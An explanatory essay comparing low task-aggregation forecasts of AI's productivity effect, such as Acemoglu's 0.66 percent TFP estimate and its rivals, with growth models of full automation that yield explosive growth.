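# Why forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ: generative AI tools and transformative AI

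## What is each kind of forecast about?

Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth vary widely. Near the low end, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025) calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and argued that the true figure was probably below 0.53 percent. Near the high end are growth models in which machines take over all human work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated an economy that automates every task within 20 years, and its growth reaches about 18 percent a year. The research group Epoch AI built a larger model of the same kind, described by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) in *GATE*. At its default settings, world output is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035, according to Cunningham's (2025)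 survey, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. For comparison, US output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

These forecasts often answer different questions. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI as a set of tools that make some existing tasks cheaper. Korinek and Suh worked out what would follow if machines could do everything that people do. Someone could accept both results without contradiction, believing that the tools will add about 1 percent to output in a decade and that machines able to do all work, if anyone builds them, will multiply the growth rate. Commentators still often present the results as rival answers to one question. For example, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) compares a gain of under 2 percent in ten years with growth of over 30 percent a year and asks who is right.

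Forecasts differ only partly because forecasters imagine different kinds of AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5 percent a year. Disagreement among the experts came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

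### Levels and growth rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital includes machines, buildings and computers. If a bakery buys a second oven and its bakers make more bread per hour, labour productivity rises, but TFP may not, because the bakery is also using more capital. If the bakers find a quicker way to use the oven they already have, both measures rise.

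One forecast can therefore yield several numbers. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms buy more equipment and output rises by more than TFP did. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent figure is for TFP. His estimate for GDP over the same ten years is 1.1 to 1.6 percent, according to MIT. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimate AI's contribution to annual TFP growth in the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points, which they calculate is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

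A level effect is a one-time rise in output or productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. An economy that produces 100 units this year and grows by 2 percent a year will produce 121.9 in ten years. If AI tools gradually raise output by a total of 1 percent over those ten years and then raise it no further, the economy will produce 123.1 in year ten and go back to growing at 2 percent. In year thirty it will produce 182.9 instead of 181.1, which is still 1 percent more.

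If AI instead raises the growth rate from 2 to 3 percent permanently, output grows from 100 to 134.4 in year ten and 242.7 in year thirty. By then it is 34 percent higher than it would have been at 2 percent growth, and the gap keeps widening. At 20 percent a year, the low end of what people usually mean by AI-driven takeoff, output passes 600 by year ten.

A level effect is easy to confuse with a growth effect because it raises growth while it is arriving. A gain of 1 percent over ten years adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and writers often quote it that way, which leaves out that the boost ends. Size does not distinguish the two either, because a level effect can be large. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek sketched a scenario that contains both effects, and Cunningham summarises the arithmetic. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive,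 and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent, which is a level effect. The scenario also adds one percentage point to annual growth, on the assumption that more productive researchers would innovate faster. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third in the baseline.

### When growth counts as explosive

Much of the literature on the high forecasts uses the term "explosive growth". The usual threshold, growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. The threshold is about ten times the modern growth rate, and Davidson points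 out that growth has risen tenfold before, though slowly. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year and a few hundred more to reach 3 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, require output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that an economy recovering from a catastrophe does not count as explosive. They note that some authors instead use the word for a growth rate that rises without limit, or for output that reaches infinity at a finite date. An economy that grew by exactly 35 percent every year would meet Davidson's definition but not these, because its growth rate would be constant. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is well below Davidson's threshold, although AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) places Korinek's work under "the explosive case".

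### Tasks, and how much of them AI does

Both kinds of forecast usually treat the economy as a collection of tasks. A task is one kind of work within a job, such as reviewing contracts or asking a patient about past illnesses (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, and adoption is the share of that exposed work that people actually do with AI. Contract review becomes exposed when software can handle it, but a law firm whose lawyers still read every page themselves has not adopted AI for that task.

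The share of work that AI could help with can be much larger than the share people use it for. In the middle of three scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume that by the start of 2030 AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by the wages paid for them, and that people use it in 40 percent of the cases where it could help. People then use AI for 12 percent of the work, so treating the 30 percent as actual use would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

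Where people do adopt AI, it can either automate a task, doing it in place of a worker, or augment the worker, who still does the task but faster. Korinek and colleagues show that, for a given cost saving, automation and augmentation raise TFP by about the same amount. The two differ in who receives the money, because automation moves the whole wage bill for the task to the owners of the machines, even when the saving is small.

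The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. An economy can rely more on tasks that have become cheap if the elasticity is above 1, but scarce tasks limit output if it is below 1. Korinek and Suh assume a value below 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

A two-task economy shows what an elasticity of 0.5 means. Suppose the tasks are equally important and people do one unit of each. Machines then take over one task and perform it in unlimited quantity, while people go on doing one unit of the other. In the standard formula that both papers use, output can at most double. Economists call the task still done by people a weak link. With an elasticity of 1, the same unlimited machine work would raise output without limit, and if machines could do both tasks, there would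 be no weak link. Much of the difference between modest and enormous forecasts depends on whether any weak links remain.

### What counts as transformative

Generative AI systems, such as large language models, produce text, code or images. In the low forecasts, generative AI is a tool that takes over or speeds up some tasks and leaves the rest unchanged. Acemoglu relied on existing estimates of exposure to AI and on early measurements of how much time or money AI saves on particular tasks, so his result reflects the capabilities of the AI those researchers studied.

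Transformative AI, in the broad sense, is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, or all of their work. Authors draw the line in different places:

- **All cognitive tasks.** Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as skilled humans. Plumbing and nursing would still need hands, human or robotic.
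- **All tasks.** Korinek and Suh define AGI in their abstract as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform, although their introduction speaks only of cognitive ones.
- **The effect on the economy.** Ajeya Cotra, whose definition Davidson reports, counts AI as transformative if it drives world output to grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek have their own economic test for the term: AI is transformative once capital can replace labour closely enough to drive growth by itself. They compare the possible result to the Industrial Revolution.

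If transformative AI is defined by its effect, for example as AI that makes the economy grow by 20 percent a year, then it would bring that growth by definition, and the only question left is whether such AI will ever exist. Defining it by capability leaves its economic effect open to debate. Someone could accept that machines will match people at every cognitive task and still doubt that output would grow much faster, for instance because physical work would limit production.

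Some forecasts are about AI that is more than a tool but less than a universal worker. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year even without rapid advances in robotics. In their mildest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI, a little above Acemoglu's estimate. Because the same model produces both results, it is harder to treat the low and high forecasts as being about different subjects.

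### If, and whether

A conditional forecast describes what would happen if some assumption held, whether or not the forecaster expects it to hold. "If the dam breaks, the village will flood" can be sound even if the dam stands for centuries. An unconditional forecast is the forecaster's view of what will happen, taking everything into account, including the chance that the dam breaks. Karger and colleagues collected both kinds from the same people, asking first for unconditional forecasts of the US economy and then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

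Most of the dramatic growth figures are conditional. Trammell and Korinek decline to say how likely their scenarios are, and Korinek and colleagues write that theirs "are not predictions". Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, is quoted by Cunningham as saying that he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, even though the model produces such a figure under some reasonable settings. Erdil and Besiroglu did give a probability, putting the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. That is a far weaker claim than 30 percent growth by 2035, and it estimates how likely an outcome is rather than what would follow from a set of assumptions.

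Acemoglu's estimate looks more like an ordinary forecast, since it gives a figure for the next ten years. But it also depends on a condition, as he says: the method holds as long as AI works by making tasks cheaper. GATE, a transformative AI model, also partly resembles an ordinary forecast, because it derives the pace of automation from investment in computing power and so produces results with dates. The table below compares typical examples from each group. Task aggregation, in the left column, means multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them.

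| | Task aggregation | Growth models with transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI assumed | Generative AI tools that do or speed up some tasks | Machines that can do nearly all cognitive work, or all work |
| Method | Share of tasks affected, times average cost saving | A model of production and investment in which machines can replace labour |
| Horizon | Usually five to ten years | Often 20 years or the long run; 2035 for the GATE figure |
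| Outcome measured | Total rise in TFP or GDP, usually a level effect | Annual growth rate of GDP or gross world product |
| Example | Acemoglu: at most 0.66 percent on TFP in ten years | Korinek and Suh: about 18 percent a year with full automation |

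## How does adding up task savings give about 1 percent over a decade?

Most low forecasts of AI's effect on growth come from task aggregation, and later authors have mostly adapted Acemoglu's version. The method is based on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of an economy's costs and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output for 0.5 percent less, because 10 percent of 5 percent is 0.5 percent. The people and money no longer needed for bookkeeping can go toward making other things, and TFP rises by about 0.5 percent.

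Hulten showed that this shortcut works generally. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, put it this way: in competitive markets, a productivity gain in one sector raises total output by the size of the gain times the size of the sector. The same holds for tasks. If task *i* accounts for a share *s* of GDP and its cost falls by a fraction *c*, then

rise in TFP ≈ *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*c*ₙ

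Tasks that AI doesn't affect contribute no savings, so the total saving is the combined share of the remaining tasks multiplied by the average saving on them.

A forecaster who uses the theorem doesn't need to know how the tasks depend on one another. In a competitive economy, firms keep spending on a task until another dollar would add no more to output there than elsewhere, so their spending on the task already reflects what a small improvement in it is worth.

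Adding up task savings doesn't reflect what a large improvement is worth. The table shows how much total output rises when the bookkeeping in the example gets cheaper, for three values of the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It assumes workers no longer needed for bookkeeping move to other tasks.

| Fall in the cost of bookkeeping | Hulten's multiplication | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
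|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.52 percent | 0.53 percent | 0.56 percent |
| 99 percent | 5 percent | 9.6 percent | 26 percent | 495 percent |

The multiplication includes only the saving on bookkeeping that firms were already paying for. If the price of bookkeeping falls by 99 percent, firms will use much more of it, and the value of the extra bookkeeping depends on the elasticity, which measures how well bookkeeping can substitute for other work. The elasticity therefore determines the gain after a fall that large, but it hardly matters after a 10 percent fall.

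For forecasts about AI tools, simply multiplying the inputs usually introduces only a small error. Korinek and colleagues ran a full model, with an elasticity of 0.5, for three scenarios extending to 2030. MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, gives both their results and the simple product of their inputs. In the mildest scenario, multiplication gives a TFP gain of 0.72 percent and the model gives 0.7 percent. The figures are 3.24 and 3.1 percent in the middle scenario, and 14.4 and 13.4 percent in the most extreme. The low forecasts are therefore low almost entirely because of the numbers economists put into the formula.

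### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu splits each half of the multiplication in two, so he has four numbers to estimate. Consider every $1,000 of US GDP. AI could do or speed up the work behind $199 of it, which is an exposure of 19.9 percent. For most of that work AI would cost more than it saved. Using AI pays in only 23 percent of it, or about $46. Not all of the $46 goes to workers, because some pays for buildings and equipment. Labour's part is 53.5 percent, or about $25. AI cuts that labour cost by 27 percent, which saves about $6.60. As a formula:

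0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy's work (19.9 percent times 23 percent) and cuts the total cost of that work by 14.4 percent (27 percent times 53.5 percent). Multiplying the two gives the 0.66 percent gain in TFP over ten years, a little under 0.07 percentage points a year.

Some writers give the result as 0.71 percent, a figure from an April 2024 draft that Cunningham quotes. It differs from the later result because of the labour share, which is not an assumption about AI. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, written two months after the draft, give Acemoglu's labour share as 57 percent, while the MIT Stone Center lists 53.5 percent for the later version. With 57 percent, the saving on total costs is 15.4 percent and the final result is 0.71 percent. The other three inputs are the same in both versions.

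Acemoglu regards 0.66 percent as an upper bound, because the experiments behind the 27 percent saving tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. An easy task, such as resetting a customer's password, has a clear measure of success that AI can learn from. In a hard task, such as deciding how to handle a customer who may be about to leave, the right decision depends on context and nobody can readily score the result, so AI learns mostly by copying people who do the same work. Acemoglu estimates that at most 73 percent of exposed work is easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. The average saving then falls to about 80 percent of its original size (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), and the gain in TFP falls from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. He calls the assumptions behind this correction speculative.

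Acemoglu converts the TFP gain into a GDP gain by adding the effect of the extra investment that higher productivity brings. In the standard growth model, output eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, so with a labour share of 57 percent, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.16 percent. Acemoglu's range is 0.93 to 1.16 percent if the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation technologies, the upper bound is about 1.4 to 1.56 percent. With the correction for hard tasks, the GDP gain is at most 0.90 percent. The often-quoted "about 1 percent" comes from these estimates. Acemoglu adds that the extra GDP from investment does not make people better off, because they have to consume less to fund it.

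### Which AI the inputs describe

The exposure figure comes from a paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, released as a draft in 2023 and published in final form in 2024. They rated how much of each task in the US economy AI could perform. Acemoglu used their most detailed measure, which they coded with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The ratings do not separate automation from augmentation or include estimates of when AI will take over a task, so a task can count as exposed whether that happens next year or in fifteen years.

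The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. They asked which vision tasks would save enough to justify the cost of building and running a system. Acemoglu applied their answer to all exposed work, including writing, programming and customer service. Aghion and Bunel object that other kinds of AI may have different costs, and that 23 percent describes costs at the time of the study. Applying it to a whole decade, they argue, amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper. MIT describes the same figure as the share of work that firms could profitably automate within ten years. The difference matters a great deal because the profitable share grows as costs fall. Svanberg and colleagues calculate that it would reach about half within ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every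 year.

The 27 percent saving is the average of two results from 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave people professional writing tasks and found that those with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, worked about 40 percent faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during online chats. The agents became 14 percent more productive. In a third study, by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked 56 percent faster. Acemoglu left it out because he thought the result was less likely to apply widely. Including it, or allowing for cheaper AI chips, raises his TFP estimate to around 0.9 percent.

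An economist who uses experimental results from 2023 to forecast the following ten years assumes that AI will save about as much per task, on average over the decade, as GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries did. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), however, reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in the leading models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. At that rate, a task would take less than half as long after ten years. The paper keeps Acemoglu's framework but replaces his 27 percent with a productivity gain of 175 percent, its projection for the middle of the decade.

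With the other three inputs unchanged, that substitution would multiply Acemoglu's result by about 6.5, to 4.3 percent. But Acemoglu treats a productivity gain and a cost saving as the same thing. The two are close only when they are small, because a cost saving can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 175 percent more productive does 2.75 times as much, so each unit of work costs 64 percent less. Converting the new and original productivity gains into cost savings gives 64 percent and 21 percent, so Acemoglu's result would triple instead of rising 6.5 times.

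Newer studies have not all found larger savings. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, lists seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and takes their average to be about 25 percent, slightly below Acemoglu's figure. But some of the later studies tested early tools. One from 2025 measured programmers using GitHub Copilot, which Peng and colleagues had tested two years earlier. The list also mixes different outcomes, such as how fast consultants work and how often applicants get hired, so its average is a rough guide at best.

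### What Acemoglu leaves out, and his reasons

Acemoglu describes four ways AI could raise productivity through the tasks people and machines do. AI can take over tasks from workers, or help workers with tasks they keep. It can also improve tasks that machines already do, such as when a better model strengthens an automated security system. Finally, it can create new tasks, in which he includes new ways of organising production. His estimate counts only the savings from taking over tasks and helping workers. He also leaves out a possible fifth effect, that AI could speed up science and so raise productivity everywhere.

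He leaves out improvements to work that is already automated because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation, which used robots, advanced manufacturing equipment and conventional software. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs highly exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots. This is evidence about where generative AI will replace or help workers, but it is weaker evidence that AI will do little for existing machines, because AI could improve a factory's control software even if no worker there uses a language model.

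Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more than savings on old ones, but he leaves them out of his estimate, partly because some would do harm. His examples include deepfakes, misleading advertising and AI-driven cyberattacks. He uses a study of social media by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues to show that such activities can raise GDP while making people worse off. They found that people will pay to use Instagram and TikTok as long as others are using them, but would prefer that nobody did. Acemoglu calculates from their results that social media brings in about $53 per user per month while doing harm equivalent to $19. He then sketches a case in which AI adds 2 percent to GDP and lowers welfare by 0.72 percent. The calculation is very speculative, as he says, and it covers only harmful new tasks, so it cannot show that the gains from good ones would be small.

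Acemoglu mentions AI's successes in predicting how proteins fold and in proposing new crystals, but judges that large scientific advances of this kind are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave this effect out of their estimate, but with less confidence. They point out that a list of several million candidate materials is of little use until somebody tests them in a laboratory, which supports Acemoglu's view that the gains will take time. But they also expect AI to help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments, and they call the timing highly uncertain, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound.

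Acemoglu writes that the exposure ratings already allow for expected improvements in several technologies, including computer vision and software built on language models, although critics sometimes say he assumed AI would stop improving in 2023. He therefore applies his result to all AI, not only generative AI. He also doubts that better AI will bring larger savings on average, because the work it reaches later will be harder to learn. He describes the numbers as a back-of-the-envelope exercise and says there is huge uncertainty about which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save.

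The answer works for exposure but not for the other inputs. The 27 percent saving is based on tools people were using by 2023, and the 23 percent figure is based on the costs of vision systems at about the same time. Someone who expects AI to become much more capable can accept the 20 percent exposure figure and still expect larger savings on each task and more tasks in which using AI pays.

Acemoglu's figure therefore depends on predictions about AI as well as on economics. It holds if AI can help with about a fifth of the economy's work, most of that work stays too expensive to hand over to AI, savings on the rest stay near those in the early experiments, and AI does not greatly speed up science before the mid-2030s. None of these predictions follows from Hulten's theorem, so an economist who accepts the theorem can reject all four and use the same formula to get a much larger number.

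### Other inputs, other answers

Several economists have added up task savings in this way, and others, including economists at the OECD and the International Monetary Fund, have used similar methods. Their estimates range from under 1 percent to 18 percent, even though they all consider AI tools of roughly the generative kind and none assumes that machines will replace people at every task.

Arnon, at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, follows Acemoglu most closely. Arnon estimates that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, almost 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The main difference is exposure. Arnon puts it at 40 percent of GDP, twice Acemoglu's figure, even though both start from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

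The cause is that they read a scale differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 so that other researchers could compare them with other measures. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages. The 0.5 group contains tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent, but Acemoglu took the score to mean exactly half. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, so he dropped the whole group.

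| Share of the task that AI could do | Weight in Acemoglu's estimate | Weight in Arnon's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Under 50 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 90 percent | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90 to 99 percent | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

If Arnon is right about this, Acemoglu's 20 percent exposure figure is too low by his own definition. Correcting it would double his estimated TFP gain to about 1.3 percent, with his other assumptions unchanged.

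Arnon starts with the 23 percent from the vision study but lets it rise over time, along with the average labour saving, which grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Gradual adoption limits the gains. Arnon expects AI to spread much as personal computers and cloud computing did, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using at work ten years after their launch. As a result, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth climbs from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in the early 2030s, then shrinks as firms run out of profitable new uses. A boost of just under 0.04 points remains permanently because the industries that use AI most, which tend to have faster productivity growth anyway, come to make up more of the economy, not because AI invents anything.

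Aghion and Bunel use exactly Acemoglu's formula and get a result ten times as large. Their central estimate is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percent over ten years, which they express as 0.68 percentage points a year. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time shows where the difference comes from. Raising exposure from 20 to 60 percent takes his 0.66 percent to 2.0 percent. Letting AI pay in 50 percent of exposed work instead of 23 percent takes it to 4.3. A labour saving of 40 percent instead of 27 brings it to 6.4, and the higher labour share does the rest.

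The exposure figure is the most questionable of these changes. It comes from a 2023 study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than at individual tasks. Their figure is not a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP would be similar. The 60 percent of work counted as exposed probably includes much that AI would help with only a little, while the savings that Aghion and Bunel apply to it come from experiments on writing, programming and customer service, which suit AI well. This combination probably overstates the gain.

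Their 50 percent for profitable use is easier to defend. It assumes that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the recent trend, whereas Acemoglu's main estimate assumes no fall. They note that doubling a chip's power does not halve the cost of using AI, so they did not choose a much higher figure even though the computing power of AI chips was growing by more than 22 percent a year.

Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent saving depends on how they read the same few experiments, not on a newer or more capable AI. They include the experiment on programmers that Acemoglu set aside. For customer service agents, they use the gain of about 25 percent reached after a few months instead of the overall 14 percent.

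Aghion and Bunel also calculate a range, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, by setting every input to the lowest or highest value they consider plausible. Acemoglu's result is at the bottom of this range. Aghion and Bunel then compare their central figure with past technology booms. If AI matched the digital boom in the United States around 2000, it would add about 0.8 points a year to productivity growth, and if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, about 1.3 points. In either case the boost would end once the whole economy had adopted AI, so AI would raise the level of productivity substantially but not its long-run growth rate.

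Baily and colleagues get their 18 percent by multiplying a 30 percent productivity gain by cognitive work's 60 percent share of the economy. Acemoglu's saving per task is similar, at 27 percent, so almost all of the gap between 18 percent and his 0.66 percent comes from how much work receives the saving. He applies his to 2.5 percent of GDP, after excluding work that AI cannot help with, work where using it would not be profitable, and the part of costs that does not go to labour. Baily and colleagues apply theirs to 60 percent, about 24 times as much.

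Baily and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration, not as a forecast of what firms will do. It shows the gain if every kind of cognitive work benefited as much as the best-studied kinds and firms used AI wherever it helped. The theorem's approximation is still fairly close for a gain this large. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between cognitive and other work, the exact gain would be about 16.6 percent instead of 18. Adding up task savings cannot account for the additional growth that Baily and colleagues expect from faster innovation.

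In March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, produced one of the most quoted estimates, that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or roughly 15 percent in total. They started with a US government database that describes the work in more than 900 occupations. According to Cunningham, they judged that AI could affect 13 of 39 types of work activity and handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They left out outdoor and physical work. They then weighted the tasks in each occupation by importance and complexity, as American Action Forum's *AI and the Labor Market* describes, and concluded that AI could replace about 25 percent of current work.

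Next they sorted jobs by exposure. They assumed AI would probably replace the worker if it could do at least half of a job, and these jobs made up 7 percent of US employment. If it could do between 10 and 49 percent of a job, they assumed it would help the worker, and these jobs made up another 63 percent. The remaining 30 percent of jobs would not change much. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* explains that productivity rises in this account because AI saves labour costs and workers spend some of the time it frees on new tasks.

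Exposure explains little of the gap between the two estimates, since Goldman's figure of 25 percent is close to Acemoglu's 20. Goldman's economists assume widespread adoption, while Acemoglu assumes that using AI is profitable in fewer than a quarter of the cases where it could help. Goldman's economists also count what workers do with the time AI saves them, including tasks that did not exist before. For each percentage point of exposed work, their estimate yields about 0.6 points of labour productivity, while Acemoglu's yields about 0.06 points of GDP. Goldman's ten years begin when adoption becomes widespread, which by the bank's reading of history happens about 20 years after a breakthrough, so its 15 percent is not a forecast for the ten years after 2023.

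| | Work AI could affect | How much of it changes | Saving or gain on that work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20 percent | 23 percent, where AI pays | 27 percent of labour costs | TFP up 0.66 percent in ten years |
| Arnon | 40 percent | 23 percent at first, with gradual adoption | 25 percent of labour costs, rising to 40 | TFP and GDP up 1.5 percent by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60 percent | 50 percent, where AI pays | 40 percent of labour costs | TFP up 6.8 percent in ten years |
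| Goldman Sachs | 25 percent | Widespread adoption | Depends on whether AI replaces or helps the worker | Labour productivity up about 15 percent in ten years, once adoption is widespread |
| Baily and colleagues | 60 percent | All of it | 30 percent productivity gain | Output up 18 percent in one or two decades |

*Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports a later note in which Goldman's economists replied to Acemoglu. They conceded that automating many exposed tasks is not cost-effective today, and that for many it may not be within ten years, though they expect falling costs to widen adoption. They disagreed more firmly about new tasks and about workers moving to other jobs. They argued that technology has historically raised growth mainly by moving workers and capital to better uses and by making new kinds of production possible, so an estimate that covers only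 savings on existing work misses most of the effect. Acemoglu agrees that good new tasks could matter a great deal, but doubts that AI developers are trying to create them. Experiments like those behind the 27 percent figure cannot settle this, because researchers can only time people on tasks that already exist.

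## What happens to growth if machines can do all the work?

Adding up task savings shows how much cheaper today's work could become. Economists who model transformative AI instead ask how fast an economy could grow if it could build machines to do all the work people do.

### Why labour limits growth

If an office keeps buying computers but never hires anyone, the first computer for each employee raises output a great deal, the second only a little, and the third is mostly unused. An economy has the same diminishing returns when it adds capital to a fixed workforce. In a standard textbook formula where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 percent. But twice as many machines cost twice as much to replace, so replacement eventually uses up everything the economy saves, and growth stops.

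Rich economies have kept growing because technology has made workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek put the gain at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. As each worker becomes able to use more capital, capital can grow at the same pace without diminishing returns. Saving more raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote lecture at the Bank of England, describes how the bottleneck on growth has changed over time. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck, because people could have more children but could not make more land. In the industrial age, factories could make more machines but not more workers, so labour became the bottleneck. If machines can do everything workers do, factories can in effect make more workers as well as more machines.

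### When output depends only on capital

Once machines can do every task, a new machine no longer needs a worker to go with it, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output *Y* becomes proportional to the capital stock *K*:

*Y* = *AK*

Here *A* is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy saves a share *s* of its output and a fraction *d* of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

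growth = *sA* − *d*

Suppose an economy has $100 of machines, a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent. If *A* is 1, the machines produce $100 of output in a year. The economy puts $25 of that into new machines and $5 of the old ones wear out, so it ends the year with $120 of machines, 20 percent more than it started with. It grows by 20 percent again the next year because the returns to machines don't diminish.

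Now suppose *A* is 0.29. The same machines produce $29, of which the economy saves $7.25. After $5 of wear, growth is 2.25 percent. Today's ratio of output to capital is roughly 0.29, since an economy that saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear and grows by about 2 percent must have a ratio close to that. If machines did all the work but produced no more per dollar than today's capital does with workers' help, the economy would grow about as fast as it does now.

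The exact ratio depends on what counts as capital. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion. Annual output is about $29 trillion, so the ratio of output to capital is 0.41 and growth would be about 5 percent, still far below 20 percent. Full automation therefore leads to very fast growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce, or if people save much more.

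| Output per unit of capital (*A*) | Growth with 25 percent saving | Growth with 50 percent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 2.25 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 0.5 | 7.5 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 | 20 percent | 45 percent |
| 1.4 | 30 percent | 65 percent |

Under full automation, even with a low *A*, growth continues without any further technological progress, and higher saving raises the growth rate permanently. Better machines also raise the growth rate, not just the level of output. If *A* rises from 1 to 1.2, for example, growth rises from 20 to 25 percent. Trammell and Korinek describe *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating.

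They also argue that expensive machines would delay full automation but not prevent it. As long as a robot costs more than the worker it could replace, firms will hire the worker. But if wages keep rising as they have for two centuries, the robot eventually becomes cheaper, even if its price never falls. The argument depends only on machines able to do all work being possible at some price, and it doesn't include a date for full automation.

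### What a machine worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to pass 30 percent a year. In their calculation, the economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI systems that can each replace one person, and technology stays fixed. The threshold is a cost per AI worker of

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 25 percent, that is about $21,000. With 20 percent, it is about $15,000.

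To estimate the actual cost, they took Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computing operations a second, and priced that much computing on Nvidia's H100 chip. The result was also about $15,000, just low enough for 30 percent growth in an economy that saves 20 percent of its output. In the *AK* equation, that requires an *A* of 1.5, about five times today's ratio of output to capital.

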